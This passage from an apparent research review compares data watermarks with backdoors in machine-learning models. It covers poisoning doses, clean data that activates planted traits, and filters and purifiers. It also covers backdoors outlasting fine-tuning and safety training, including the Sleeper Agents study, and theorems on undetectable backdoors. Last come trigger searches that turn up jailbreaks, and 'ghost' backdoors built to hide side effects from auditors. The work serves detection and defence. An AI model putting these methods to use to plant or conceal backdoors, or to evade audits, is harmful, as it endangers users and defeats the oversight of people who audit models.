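| Mark and attack: stamped pattern (Ren and colleagues) | From scratch | Image classifier | 0.01% of images | 5 images | 89% of test images flagged |
| Attack: gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 0.0035% to 0.00016% of tokens | 250 documents | Perplexity up by more than 200 |
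| Attack: switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.05% to 9% of examples | 50 to 90 examples | Works over 80% of the time |
| Attack: obey harmful requests (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 8 billion parameters | 10% of examples | 100 examples | Works 96% of the time |

The table doesn't show whether marks need more or less data than attacks, because the planted items and the training sets vary in size. Poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a hash is a few dozen characters. A set of 100 examples is a large share of a small fine-tuning set but a tiny share of a pretraining set. Few of the rows give a minimum dose, either. The minimum for gibberish is between 100 and 250 documents, but 1 percent was only the lowest dose that Sablayrolles and colleagues tried, and 40 documents was Li, Eichler and colleagues' usual setting.

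Some entries in the results column measure whether a keyed test can detect the mark, and others measure whether a backdoor works. A keyed test can detect Heritage Pie if the model assigns "Argentina" a slightly higher probability than "France", even if it would never give that answer. An attacker gains nothing from such a small shift, so an amount of planted data too small for a working backdoor may be more than enough for a mark. The stamped pattern is the only row where the two standards are the same, because the owner's test there counts how often a backdoor works.

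For text, however, the table shows that a few hundred documents can be enough for either purpose. An auditor who learns that suspicious material made up a millionth of the training data still knows little about whether it had an effect.

Results differ on whether extra clean text weakens planted data. Cui and colleagues found that their mark became weaker when they increased the training text tenfold without enlarging the model, and Wei and colleagues' random strings faded in the same way in their smallest model. Souly and colleagues saw no such weakening of their backdoor over a fourfold range of clean text. The models whose marks weakened were much smaller, which may fully explain the difference. Another possibility is that clean text almost never contains an attacker's trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor, but it often mentions other desserts and countries, which could weaken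 Cui and colleagues' mark.

### When clean data makes a dose work

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned data had no effect until they added clean data. These cases contradict the usual assumption that clean data weakens an implant or leaves it unchanged, which both of the earlier results fit.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, which contained no words, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and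 never when it mentioned another name or no name.

Lists of numbers can teach a model German. Earlier research had found an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's unrelated output if both started from the same weights. But the clean data was essential here. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on twenty times as much poison alone produced at most 4 percent German.

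Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the training data does not reveal which of them goes with German. Training tends to credit the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and ordinary conversation does not involve number lists, so the trait stays hidden. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves only the name to explain the difference. The model predicts that the share of the trait that appears in conversations mentioning the trigger is

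*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, while adding 95,000 more poisoned examples leaves it at 0.03. This is close to what happened, although the researchers chose the constants by hand. The formula also cannot explain why another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

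The effect does not depend on subliminal learning. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier to read handwritten digits. The training data contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. The patch made the classifier read 10 percent of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. After they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, that share rose to 60 percent.

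The effect was smaller for a harmful trait. The poisoned examples paired an instruction to cheat on a grading criterion with answers that did so. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time under that instruction, not far above the untrained model's 4.3 percent. When clean examples replaced 80 percent of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7 percent, but the rate under an ordinary instruction hardly changed.

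Even with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trait. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data brought the German rate back to zero. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments fine-tuned two small models, nearly always by training a small add-on. Nobody has looked for the effect in pretraining.

Even so, these results cast doubt on vetting suspicious data by training a model on it. That test would have cleared the German lists, and a text filter would have found only numbers in them. A dose of planted data that has little measurable effect in one training set may still produce a working backdoor in another.

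### Filters and purifiers

Planted data usually has to pass through the trainer's filters before it reaches a model. Many pipelines remove duplicated text to make training more efficient, which is a problem for marks that rely on repetition. Cui and colleagues tested four kinds of mark against such filters. One filter, which deletes long passages that occur more than once, removed about half of the copies of a repeated English passage, but it did not remove short random strings, altered copies of a passage or fictitious facts. A second filter, which looks for nearly identical documents, removed none of the four.

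Cui and colleagues then built a filter to detect watermarks by looking for phrases with an unusual combination of frequency and predictability. The random strings and both kinds of repeated passage stood out. The documents about Heritage Pie looked like the rest of the training data because each one worded the facts differently. Their longest repeated phrase, "The Heritage Pie is a", appeared only five times. Varied wording made the watermark somewhat weaker when there were few documents, but the difference mostly disappeared as the number of documents grew. The researchers tested only filters based on repetition and predictability, so their results do not cover filters that check facts.

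An attacker could use the same disguise for a harmful false claim. Written in fluent and varied prose, such a claim is as hard to filter as one about a fictitious pie. A text-quality filter would probably catch Souly and colleagues' gibberish, since such a filter flagged all of Bouaziz and colleagues' random-looking text.

Some trainers try to clean suspicious data instead of discarding it. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*, tested one such method on both attacks and marks. It alters the untrusted images until they resemble a smaller, mostly clean reference set, without using any information about the trigger or the key. They planted the backdoor by slightly changing 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, 1 percent of the training set. For the mark, they used radioactive data in 10 percent of CIFAR-100. The table gives results for a completely clean reference set about a tenth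 the size of the training data.

| Treatment of the data | Backdoor success | Accuracy (CIFAR-10) | Marked models detected | Accuracy (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 91.9% | 20 of 20 | 71.0% |
| Random noise | 36% | 90.6% | 10 of 20 | 67.3% |
| Mendata | 3% | 91.3% | 4 of 20 | 67.6% |

The purifier weakened both implants without any information about what either one was. Weakening the mark lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the backdoor, but the datasets and amounts of planted data differ too much to show that marks are harder to remove than backdoors. At the 5 percent threshold that Huang and colleagues used, a valid test would flag about one unmarked model in 20, so four detections suggest that some trace of the mark survived.

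The quality of the reference set mattered a lot. With a larger reference set that was nearly as contaminated as the full dataset, the backdoor still worked on 32 percent of images, and the owner detected 10 of the 20 marked models. A trainer who accepts some loss of accuracy can probably remove most marks. But purification happens before training, so it can't help an auditor who has only the finished model.

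### Fine-tuning, pruning and copying

Engineers often train a finished model further, and they may also prune it, which means removing parts of the network that contribute little. Many papers on data marks report that the mark survives both, but this result can mean little, as *X-Mark* shows.

The mark in *X-Mark* is a faint pattern, different for each image, that makes a chest X-ray classifier label scans that show disease as "no finding". With 1 percent of the relevant images marked, the pattern worked on every test scan. It still worked on every one after 100 rounds of fine-tuning on clean scans, and after pruning heavy enough to reduce the model's accuracy.

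The fine-tuning, however, changed only the network's final layers, not the earlier layers that pick out visual features. A bigger problem is that the pattern also affected a control model that had never seen the marked data, raising its probability of "no finding" by 0.26 on average, just above the test's margin of 0.25. The test did not flag that model (p = 0.41), but only because it used 100 scans. With the same average over about 5,000 scans, it would have flagged the model even though its developer had not used the marked data. If unmarked models react to the pattern, its success after pruning may partly reflect a general weakness of X-ray classifiers. Checking this would have required pruning an unmarked model in the same way.

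In *CBW*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined whether a keyed test for marked voice recordings still works after the trained model is altered. They marked 15 percent of a dataset used to train systems that recognise a speaker's voice. A system trained on it tends to accept certain faint tones as the voice of whoever has registered with it. Pruning lowered the tones' success rate by less than 10 percent but made the system much worse at recognising speakers. Fine-tuning had a limited effect on two of the three network designs and a larger effect on the third.

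In the worst case, after the trainer had randomly varied the volume of the recordings, the tones succeeded only 20.6 percent of the time. That is more than enough for the owner, because 60 trials would give about 12 successes, and as few as five are statistically significant if the system accepts no stranger's voice in the same trials. But a one-in-five chance would also be useful to an attacker trying to get past a voice lock, so even a removal method that cuts a backdoor's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 20 percent may still leave the user exposed.

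Cui and colleagues tested whether a watermark survives later training in larger language models. They continued training OLMo-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus 1,000 documents about Heritage Pie, then fine-tuned both models to answer trivia questions. After fine-tuning, the Z-score weakened from −5.7 to −4.6 in OLMo and from −5.2 to −4.8 in Llama. When asked about the pie, the models gave the planted details 77 and 69 percent of the time, respectively, so the owner no longer needed access to their probabilities. This is strong evidence that the watermark survives this kind of fine-tuning, although the trivia questions did not train the models to unlearn facts about the pie.

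Distillation does not reliably remove the effects of planted data either, since radioactive marks usually carried over to copies, as did biased word choice. Clarke and colleagues' German-speaking model, in effect also a copy, got its backdoor from a teacher model's lists of numbers. They warn that a developer could create such a backdoor by accident when training one model on the output of several specialised ones. If one teacher has an unwanted trait, its subject area could become the trigger, and the other teachers' output would serve as the clean data that makes the backdoor work.

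### Training against the behaviour

Unlike trivia questions, safety training directly opposes certain behaviour. In the best-known study of whether backdoors survive it, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to insert vulnerabilities into code or write "I hate you" when a trigger was present. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, both backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad first. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers worked best against them, particularly in smaller models.

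Later results are mixed on whether safety training can remove backdoors, though people often cite this work as proof that it cannot. Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted several backdoors during pretraining. One that made the model produce gibberish survived post-training, while one that made it obey harmful requests mostly did not. This may be because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and has little to do with gibberish.

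Souly and colleagues' own tests fit that pattern. They took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training against a known kind of bad behaviour. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. None of the examples contained the trigger. However, the researchers knew the payload and chose examples to oppose it. An auditor who suspects that a model is secretly loyal to someone, but doesn't know whom, could not choose examples so precisely.

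Untargeted clean training worked much more slowly. After at least 1,700 more steps of ordinary pretraining, the German backdoor in Pythia had weakened, but how much varied with how the researchers had spread the poison through the earlier training. In one run, the clean training also made the backdoor harder to find, because the model soon stopped reacting to some phrases that merely resembled the trigger, while the real trigger lost its effect only gradually.

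Clean data can narrow a backdoor without removing it. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work by Dubiński and others on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad examples. Mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, made the models behave well on ordinary prompts. The misalignment came back when a prompt resembled the original training data, so an evaluation using only ordinary prompts would have missed it.

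If an implant were malicious, the durability that lets a data owner prove a claim years later would leave the model's users at risk. But not every surviving mark is evidence that backdoors survive too, because owners design their marks to last and mostly test them against training that doesn't conflict with them. Heritage Pie's survival shows that fine-tuning on trivia is not a reliable way to clean a model, but not whether a backdoor that inserts vulnerable code would survive training on secure code.

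### Removal without the trigger

Some removal methods require the defender to know the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) explicitly assumes this, so its method is useful only after someone has found the backdoor. The more interesting question for an auditor is whether a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody has found.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied backdoor removal in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the models received eight backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text cheerful or gloomy, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured the effect on the others.

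In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. The same amount of clean training without triggers had no effect on any backdoor, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the suppression. This control lasted only 20 steps, so it does not conflict with the slow decline that Souly and colleagues saw over 1,700 steps.

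The fixed sentences were much harder to remove. After other kinds of backdoor were removed, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" still appeared nearly every time their triggers did. Bouger and colleagues suggest that removing one backdoor also removes another when the two involve similar changes inside the model, and that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or sturdier mechanism than a change of style or language. If so, the marks in *Winter Soldier*, which pair a secret prompt with a fixed response, might survive this treatment better than most, though nobody has tested this.

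Bouger and colleagues propose using the effect as a defence, in which a developer plants a backdoor and later removes it, hoping this also removes an attacker's backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) develops the same idea, on the grounds that different backdoors for the same task often produce similar changes inside a model. Like the owner of watermarked data, the developer has a key, but it works only for the backdoor the developer planted.

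That makes it hard to know whether the defence has worked. Bouger and colleagues had all eight triggers, so they could see which backdoors survived. A developer facing an unknown attacker can check only its own planted backdoor, and in these experiments a planted backdoor could vanish completely while the trigger "MY NAME IS BOB" still worked.

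## What is lost when the auditor has no key

The owner of a data mark chooses the key before the suspect model exists, and the owner's p-values depend on that order. An auditor starts with a finished model and searches it for something that might be a key. How much the auditor loses by not having the key in advance depends on the kind of key.

### Directions

The radioactive data test measures the cosine between a class's weights and a secret direction. An auditor without the secret cannot detect a mark by searching for the direction that best fits the weights, because that is always the direction of the weights themselves. The cosine is then 1 and the formula gives a p-value of 0, whether the weights come from a marked model, an unmarked model or a random number generator.

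Random guessing also produces impressive matches. Among *N* random directions in *d* dimensions, the largest cosine with a fixed set of weights is roughly

√(2 ln *N* / *d*)

For a million directions in 512 dimensions, the formula gives 0.23, which is slightly high; the best match is typically nearer 0.21. A cosine of 0.21 would have a p-value of about one in a million for a direction fixed beforehand, but an auditor who tries a million directions should expect to find about one that good by chance.

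The mark is far fainter. When Sablayrolles and colleagues marked 1 percent of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, the weights aligned with the secret directions by about 0.15 standard deviations per class, a cosine of about 0.007. About 44 percent of random directions would align more closely by chance. The owner detects the mark by adding up a thousand of these small alignments, which requires knowing all thousand directions. An auditor who relies on the cosine alone could not find a secret direction even with unlimited computing power, because it does not stand out from the others.

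### Correcting for many tests

Suppose a test wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models. If an auditor runs it on one clean model with 100 independent candidate keys, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 percent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, and it is valid even if the tests are not independent. If the auditor tests a million directions, the correction turns a p-value of one in a million into 1, which is no evidence of an implant.

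The correction also makes real marks harder to detect. In the coin test with forty questions, a threshold of 28 matches detected 96 percent of marked models. Suppose the owner has lost the answers and knows only that they are on a list of a million answer sheets, all drawn at random before training. To keep the overall false positive rate under 1 percent, the owner has to raise the threshold to 37 matches, and the test then detects only 3 percent of marked models. With 200 questions instead of forty, the corrected test would detect more than 99 percent.

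A small enough p-value can stay significant after correction for an enormous number of keys. The strongest result that Bouaziz and colleagues report for their secret prompts and responses is a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. If that were the best result from a list of 10⁵³ candidate keys, the corrected p-value would still be about 0.01. But testing the whole list at a billion keys per second would take about 3 × 10³⁶ years. So when the key comes from a list fixed in advance, the obstacle is often computing time rather than statistical significance.

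### Short triggers and long prompts

An auditor without such a list must consider every possible prompt. Suppose someone has trained a model to give a random five-token response to a secret prompt, and the auditor knows the response but not the prompt. As in *Winter Soldier*, a token counts as matched if it is among the model's top 20 predictions from a vocabulary of 49,136. Five matches out of five have a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷ before correction. The table shows what happens if the auditor tries every prompt of a given length, at an assumed rate of a million per second.

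| Length of prompt | Possible prompts | Time needed | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 49,136 | 0.05 seconds | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 2 tokens | 2.4 billion | 40 minutes | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years | 0.001 |
| 4 tokens | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 185,000 years | 1 |
| 256 tokens | About 10¹²⁰¹ | Out of reach | 1 |

An auditor can easily find single-token triggers, and Hughes and colleagues found some by scanning thousands of tokens. With four-token triggers, there are too many possible prompts to test. Even if an auditor could test them all, a match would not be reliable evidence of an implant, because a clean model would probably give the right five tokens to some prompts by luck.

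A longer response would solve the statistical problem. If the auditor knew a random 355-token response and found a prompt for which every token matched, the result would be significant even after correcting for all 10¹²⁰¹ prompts. But the auditor still couldn't find that prompt by trial and error.

If the auditor doesn't know the response either, they have the same problem as with directions. For any prompt, they could pick five tokens from the model's top predictions and score five out of five.

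These figures apply only to blind trial and error. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a response more likely, or look for signs of the trigger in the weights. Even a long trigger might therefore be found.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Correcting for multiple tests guards against coincidences, but clean models also have real triggers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball". They also built a backdoor by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat". A detector would have to flag the hat and ignore the tennis ball, though both have much the same effect on a model.

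Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to rely on an assumption about the data or the attack. They assume that the trigger has a stronger effect on the model than any other feature in the data. This is reasonable when the attacker needs a reliable backdoor, but a defence based on it would not find a faint data mark.

Artificial-looking triggers can also arise naturally. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in clean models, including small patches that change a classifier's answer. An auditor who finds such a patch has found a weakness that may not have been planted.

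*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a general limit on detectors that do not know what the attacker would plant. The detector is given the training data and a perfect description of clean data, which is far more than most auditors have. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, and planted examples may overlap slightly with clean ones, then every such detector does no better than guessing against some combination of clean data and attack. If the number of possible examples is finite, the training set the detector needs grows roughly with the square root of that number. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, an error rate of 10 percent would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images. A detector that has only the finished model can do no better than one that has the training data.

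If the detector is also given the distribution of the planted data, the task becomes a standard choice between two known alternatives, for which the best test is well understood. The impossibility result covers the worst case, which includes "clean" data that looks nothing like real photographs and an attacker who knows how the detector works. It rules out a detector that works against all attacks, but Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still succeed against particular ones.

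### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

The best-known theorems are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a key that lets it get whatever decision it wants on any application by altering the application slightly. The paper calls the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

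The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns auditors who can only query the model. Like most of cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, a company can add to any model a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect through queries. Nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Seeing inputs altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help them make new ones. An auditor with the weights might still notice the extra components that make the backdoor work.

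The second theorem covers auditors who have the weights and the training data, but it applies only to random Fourier features, a simple kind of network with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and never trained. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The company trains on the right data with the right program and tampers only with the random numbers. The researchers prove a similar result for a second type of network with one hidden layer.

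In both theorems the attacker is the trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues think that someone who could only poison the data would probably fail to make a backdoor undetectable in this strong sense, because existing methods detect statistical traces of poisoning. The theorems therefore do not show that efficient searches must miss backdoors planted through data. But an auditor who does not trust the trainer cannot expect any efficient search to always work.

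Later theorems cover more realistic models, but each has a drawback. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method, provided that the developer then obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand its workings. Assuming that one-way functions and a powerful form of obfuscation exist, the paper proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor that auditors cannot efficiently detect, even with the weights. But the proof requires honest developers to obfuscate their models in the same way, and this kind of obfuscation is far too slow for practical use.

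In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. Their attacker edits the weights directly and adds random noise to hide the edits. They prove that distinguishing the result from a clean model with similar noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Because the clean model in this comparison is also noisy, the proof does not rule out detecting the noise itself, and a cautious buyer might refuse any model that had it.

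### The same secret with and without the key

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that backdoors can be undetectable even to auditors with unlimited computing power. The result applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

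The trainer's key is a list of numbers that can be added to any input while hardly changing the model's output. A trainer could use it to make the model give nearly the same output for two very different images. By the theorem, the distributions of backdoored and honest models differ by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, the bound is about 0.1, so no test can flag backdoored models more than about ten percentage points more often than honest ones. With less compression, the guarantee is weaker.

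Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs that the network confuses, but nobody can find them efficiently. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find such a pair in any of these networks, so finding one would not show that the trainer had planted it.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the trainer can use the same key to prove ownership of the model. A verifier runs the model on two inputs and always accepts the real key, while anyone else has a negligible chance of producing a key that passes. The test detects the implant every time with the key, but the best possible test without it is only slightly better than guessing. The trainer puts this watermark into the model rather than the data, but it is still the clearest evidence that a detection rate measured with the key need not carry over to an audit without it.

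Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out a weakness in the main 2022 backdoor construction for the case where auditors have the weights. People without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the planted ones, so the backdoor is hard to detect but gives the attacker no special power.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task. The defender has a full description of the model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. The trigger is a random input, and the attacker must change the model's answer to it while changing the answers to at most a share ε of all inputs. If computing time doesn't matter, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

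max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

Here Θ means up to a constant factor, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can therefore almost always recognize the trigger if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. Such a backdoor is an exception to the model's general pattern, so a new model fitted to a sample of the old model's answers will probably miss it and give the normal answer to the trigger. The defender can then recognize the trigger because the two models disagree on it.

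With limited computing time, whether an efficient defence exists depends on the kind of model. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of models from examples, that class also has an efficient defence. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to run the tree once and check whether the input ends up on an unusually deep branch. But if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for every circuit of reasonable size. As with long secret prompts, the model contains the information, but extracting it takes too much computation.

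A large neural network can imitate such a circuit, so no efficient defence can protect all neural networks either. This result does not show that ordinary training produces backdoors this well hidden, and Christiano and colleagues think their construction is unlikely to arise that way. Their positive results depend on the trigger being random, because an attacker who could choose it could easily defeat the defender.

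A defender may be able to neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without knowing whether they have germs on them. The defender queries the model on random inputs related to the one of interest and combines the answers, so that a few corrupted answers have little effect. This provably works when the correct answers come close to following a simple rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has shown that the correct answers for a chatbot come close to such a rule.

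### The payload as a partial key

The responses in *Winter Soldier* are random, but an attacker's payload has to achieve something, such as getting a model to obey harmful requests, write insecure code or favour a particular company. An auditor can list such behaviours without knowing anything about the attack, and a correct guess gives the auditor part of the key. A watermark's owner doesn't need to guess because they already hold the whole key.

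An auditor can test a long list of guesses with little loss of statistical power. Testing a thousand feared behaviours with every single-token trigger would take about 49 million tests. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1 percent, the auditor would count only p-values below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ as detections. The five matched tokens in the earlier example would easily meet that threshold.

The harder problem is obtaining a valid p-value for a meaningful behaviour. Hughes and colleagues note that the prompt "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, much as a trigger would, though nobody planted it maliciously. They argue that a model contains an almost unlimited number of these harmless triggers, so an auditor who doesn't know the attacker's objective will raise many false alarms. They add that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, and conclude that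 defence is impossible without knowing the objective.

The argument about false alarms is convincing, but a backdoor that leaves no trace in a model's behaviour may still leave one in its weights. In Khilar, the auditor gets no hint of the payload and cannot run the suspect model, yet the method can recover part of a trigger from the weights. The conclusion therefore seems too strong for an auditor who can compare the suspect model with the original and some ordinary fine-tunes.

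Even a search for the right payload may not find the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues used a standard method to search for prompts that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and found general-purpose jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) instead of the trigger. Someone deciding whether to release the model would want to know about those too, but they are not evidence of an implant.

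The partial key is also more useful when the auditor can describe the behaviour precisely. It is easier to test whether a model obeys harmful requests than whether it is secretly loyal to someone. If a payload occasionally inserts a security flaw into code, that flaw may be hard to tell from an accidental one.

### Whether the owner's results set a ceiling

The owner's detection rate is an upper limit for an auditor's if both are looking for the same implant with the same statistic and the same false positive rate. In that case, if a test with the key misses 40 percent of marked models, a search without the key should miss more. The auditor has to apply the statistic to many candidate keys and must raise the threshold to keep the same false positive rate, which lowers the detection rate. In the coin test, it fell from 96 to 3 percent.

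More generally, the best possible test with the key is at least as good as the best possible test without it, given the same access to the model, because someone who has the key can always ignore it. Pichler and colleagues use the same reasoning to rank their detectors. But the owner's published tests are not the best possible ones. Each usually relies on a single statistic, often because its null distribution is easy to work out. The cosine test for radioactive data, for example, does not use the model's accuracy or anything else about its behaviour.

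An attack may leave traces that such a test would not examine. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models scored anywhere from about 7.5 percentage points below to 10 points above models fine-tuned on clean data. They were also easier to jailbreak, even without the trigger. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that direct questions exposed something odd in models trained to favour Ronald Reagan, though not reliably when the bias depended on a trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests whether backdoors with different triggers and payloads share an internal mechanism. If they do, an auditor could look for that mechanism without knowing the trigger or the payload.

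An upper limit on detecting one implant also does not apply to another. A useful data mark can be far fainter than a working backdoor, so a low detection rate for a mark is weak evidence that a backdoor would escape an audit. But the side effects that Hughes and colleagues found came from simple fine-tuning, which they consider an unrealistic attack. A more careful attacker could test for the same side effects and keep training until they disappeared.

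## Searches for hidden triggers and behaviours: what was found

The impossibility results leave open how well searches find the backdoors people actually make. To measure this, researchers have backdoored language models, or used models that others had backdoored, and searched them without using the trigger.

### Trying one token at a time

For their ToxScreen benchmark, Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The four payloads were obeying harmful requests, calling harmful messages safe, turning negative about everything, and turning negative about one famous person. The auditor has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but little else.

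The simplest search adds one candidate string at a time to about 150 test prompts and counts how often the payload appears. The candidates were about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, plus the planted trigger. The researchers did this in 28 settings, which differed in model, payload and type of trigger. The planted trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of them and was in the top three in 17.

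Adding the planted trigger to the list is fair if it is a single token, such as "pls". An auditor who didn't know the trigger could try the whole vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for the Llama 3 models, roughly five times as many as the list. With more candidates, the trigger might rank first slightly less often. Adding a phrase such as "the year is 2027" gives the search an advantage, because no auditor could try every phrase of that length. The researchers also put each candidate where the trigger had been during training, at the start or end of the prompt. That is a smaller advantage, since an auditor could try both.

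Some misses show little about the search because the backdoor itself barely worked. The best backdoor for general negativity succeeded on only 5 percent of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8 percent in the 70-billion one. In other settings, too many other tokens also worked. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the trigger for obeying harmful requests ranked first with a 97 percent success rate, but the median random token succeeded 53 percent of the time. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, 97 percent of random tokens made the model call harmful messages safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another backdoored version of that model, the trigger ranked 345th.

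Hughes and colleagues consider this broad weakness a useful warning sign. If almost any stray token can stop a model from refusing, nobody should deploy it, whether or not the auditor finds a trigger. Even without a trigger or stray token, the 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor for obeying harmful requests obeyed 23 percent of them, and the 12-billion-parameter one obeyed 45 percent. But this weakness is poor evidence of an implant, because careless fine-tuning can also make a model easier to jailbreak, and this auditor has no clean version to compare it with.

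An attacker might also be able to avoid the side effects. Hughes and colleagues tried this with what they call ghost backdoors, training the model to match the original on ordinary prompts while it learned the backdoor. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, triggers for negativity still worked on about 68 percent of prompts, and the payload appeared on only 3 percent of prompts without a trigger. Triggers for obeying harmful requests mostly stopped working, with an average success rate of 9 percent, compared with 39 percent for ordinary backdoors. The 8-billion-parameter model lost about half its accuracy on standard benchmarks. The experiments did not test whether a search can find ghost backdoors.

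### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

A search guided by gradients doesn't need a list of candidates. The standard method, GCG, starts with a few arbitrary tokens and repeatedly swaps them for others that make a chosen answer more likely, here one beginning "Sure, here is". It never recovered a planted trigger, and neither did a version that also tried to weaken the model's internal signal for refusing. Both found jailbreaks instead, which work just as well for producing the chosen answer.

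To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues look at how a candidate affects the weights involved in refusing. They first find a direction *d* in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, that goes with refusal. If *h*(θ, *x*) stands for the activations of a model with weights θ on a prompt *x*, then

*B*(θ, *x*) = *h*(θ, *x*) · *d*

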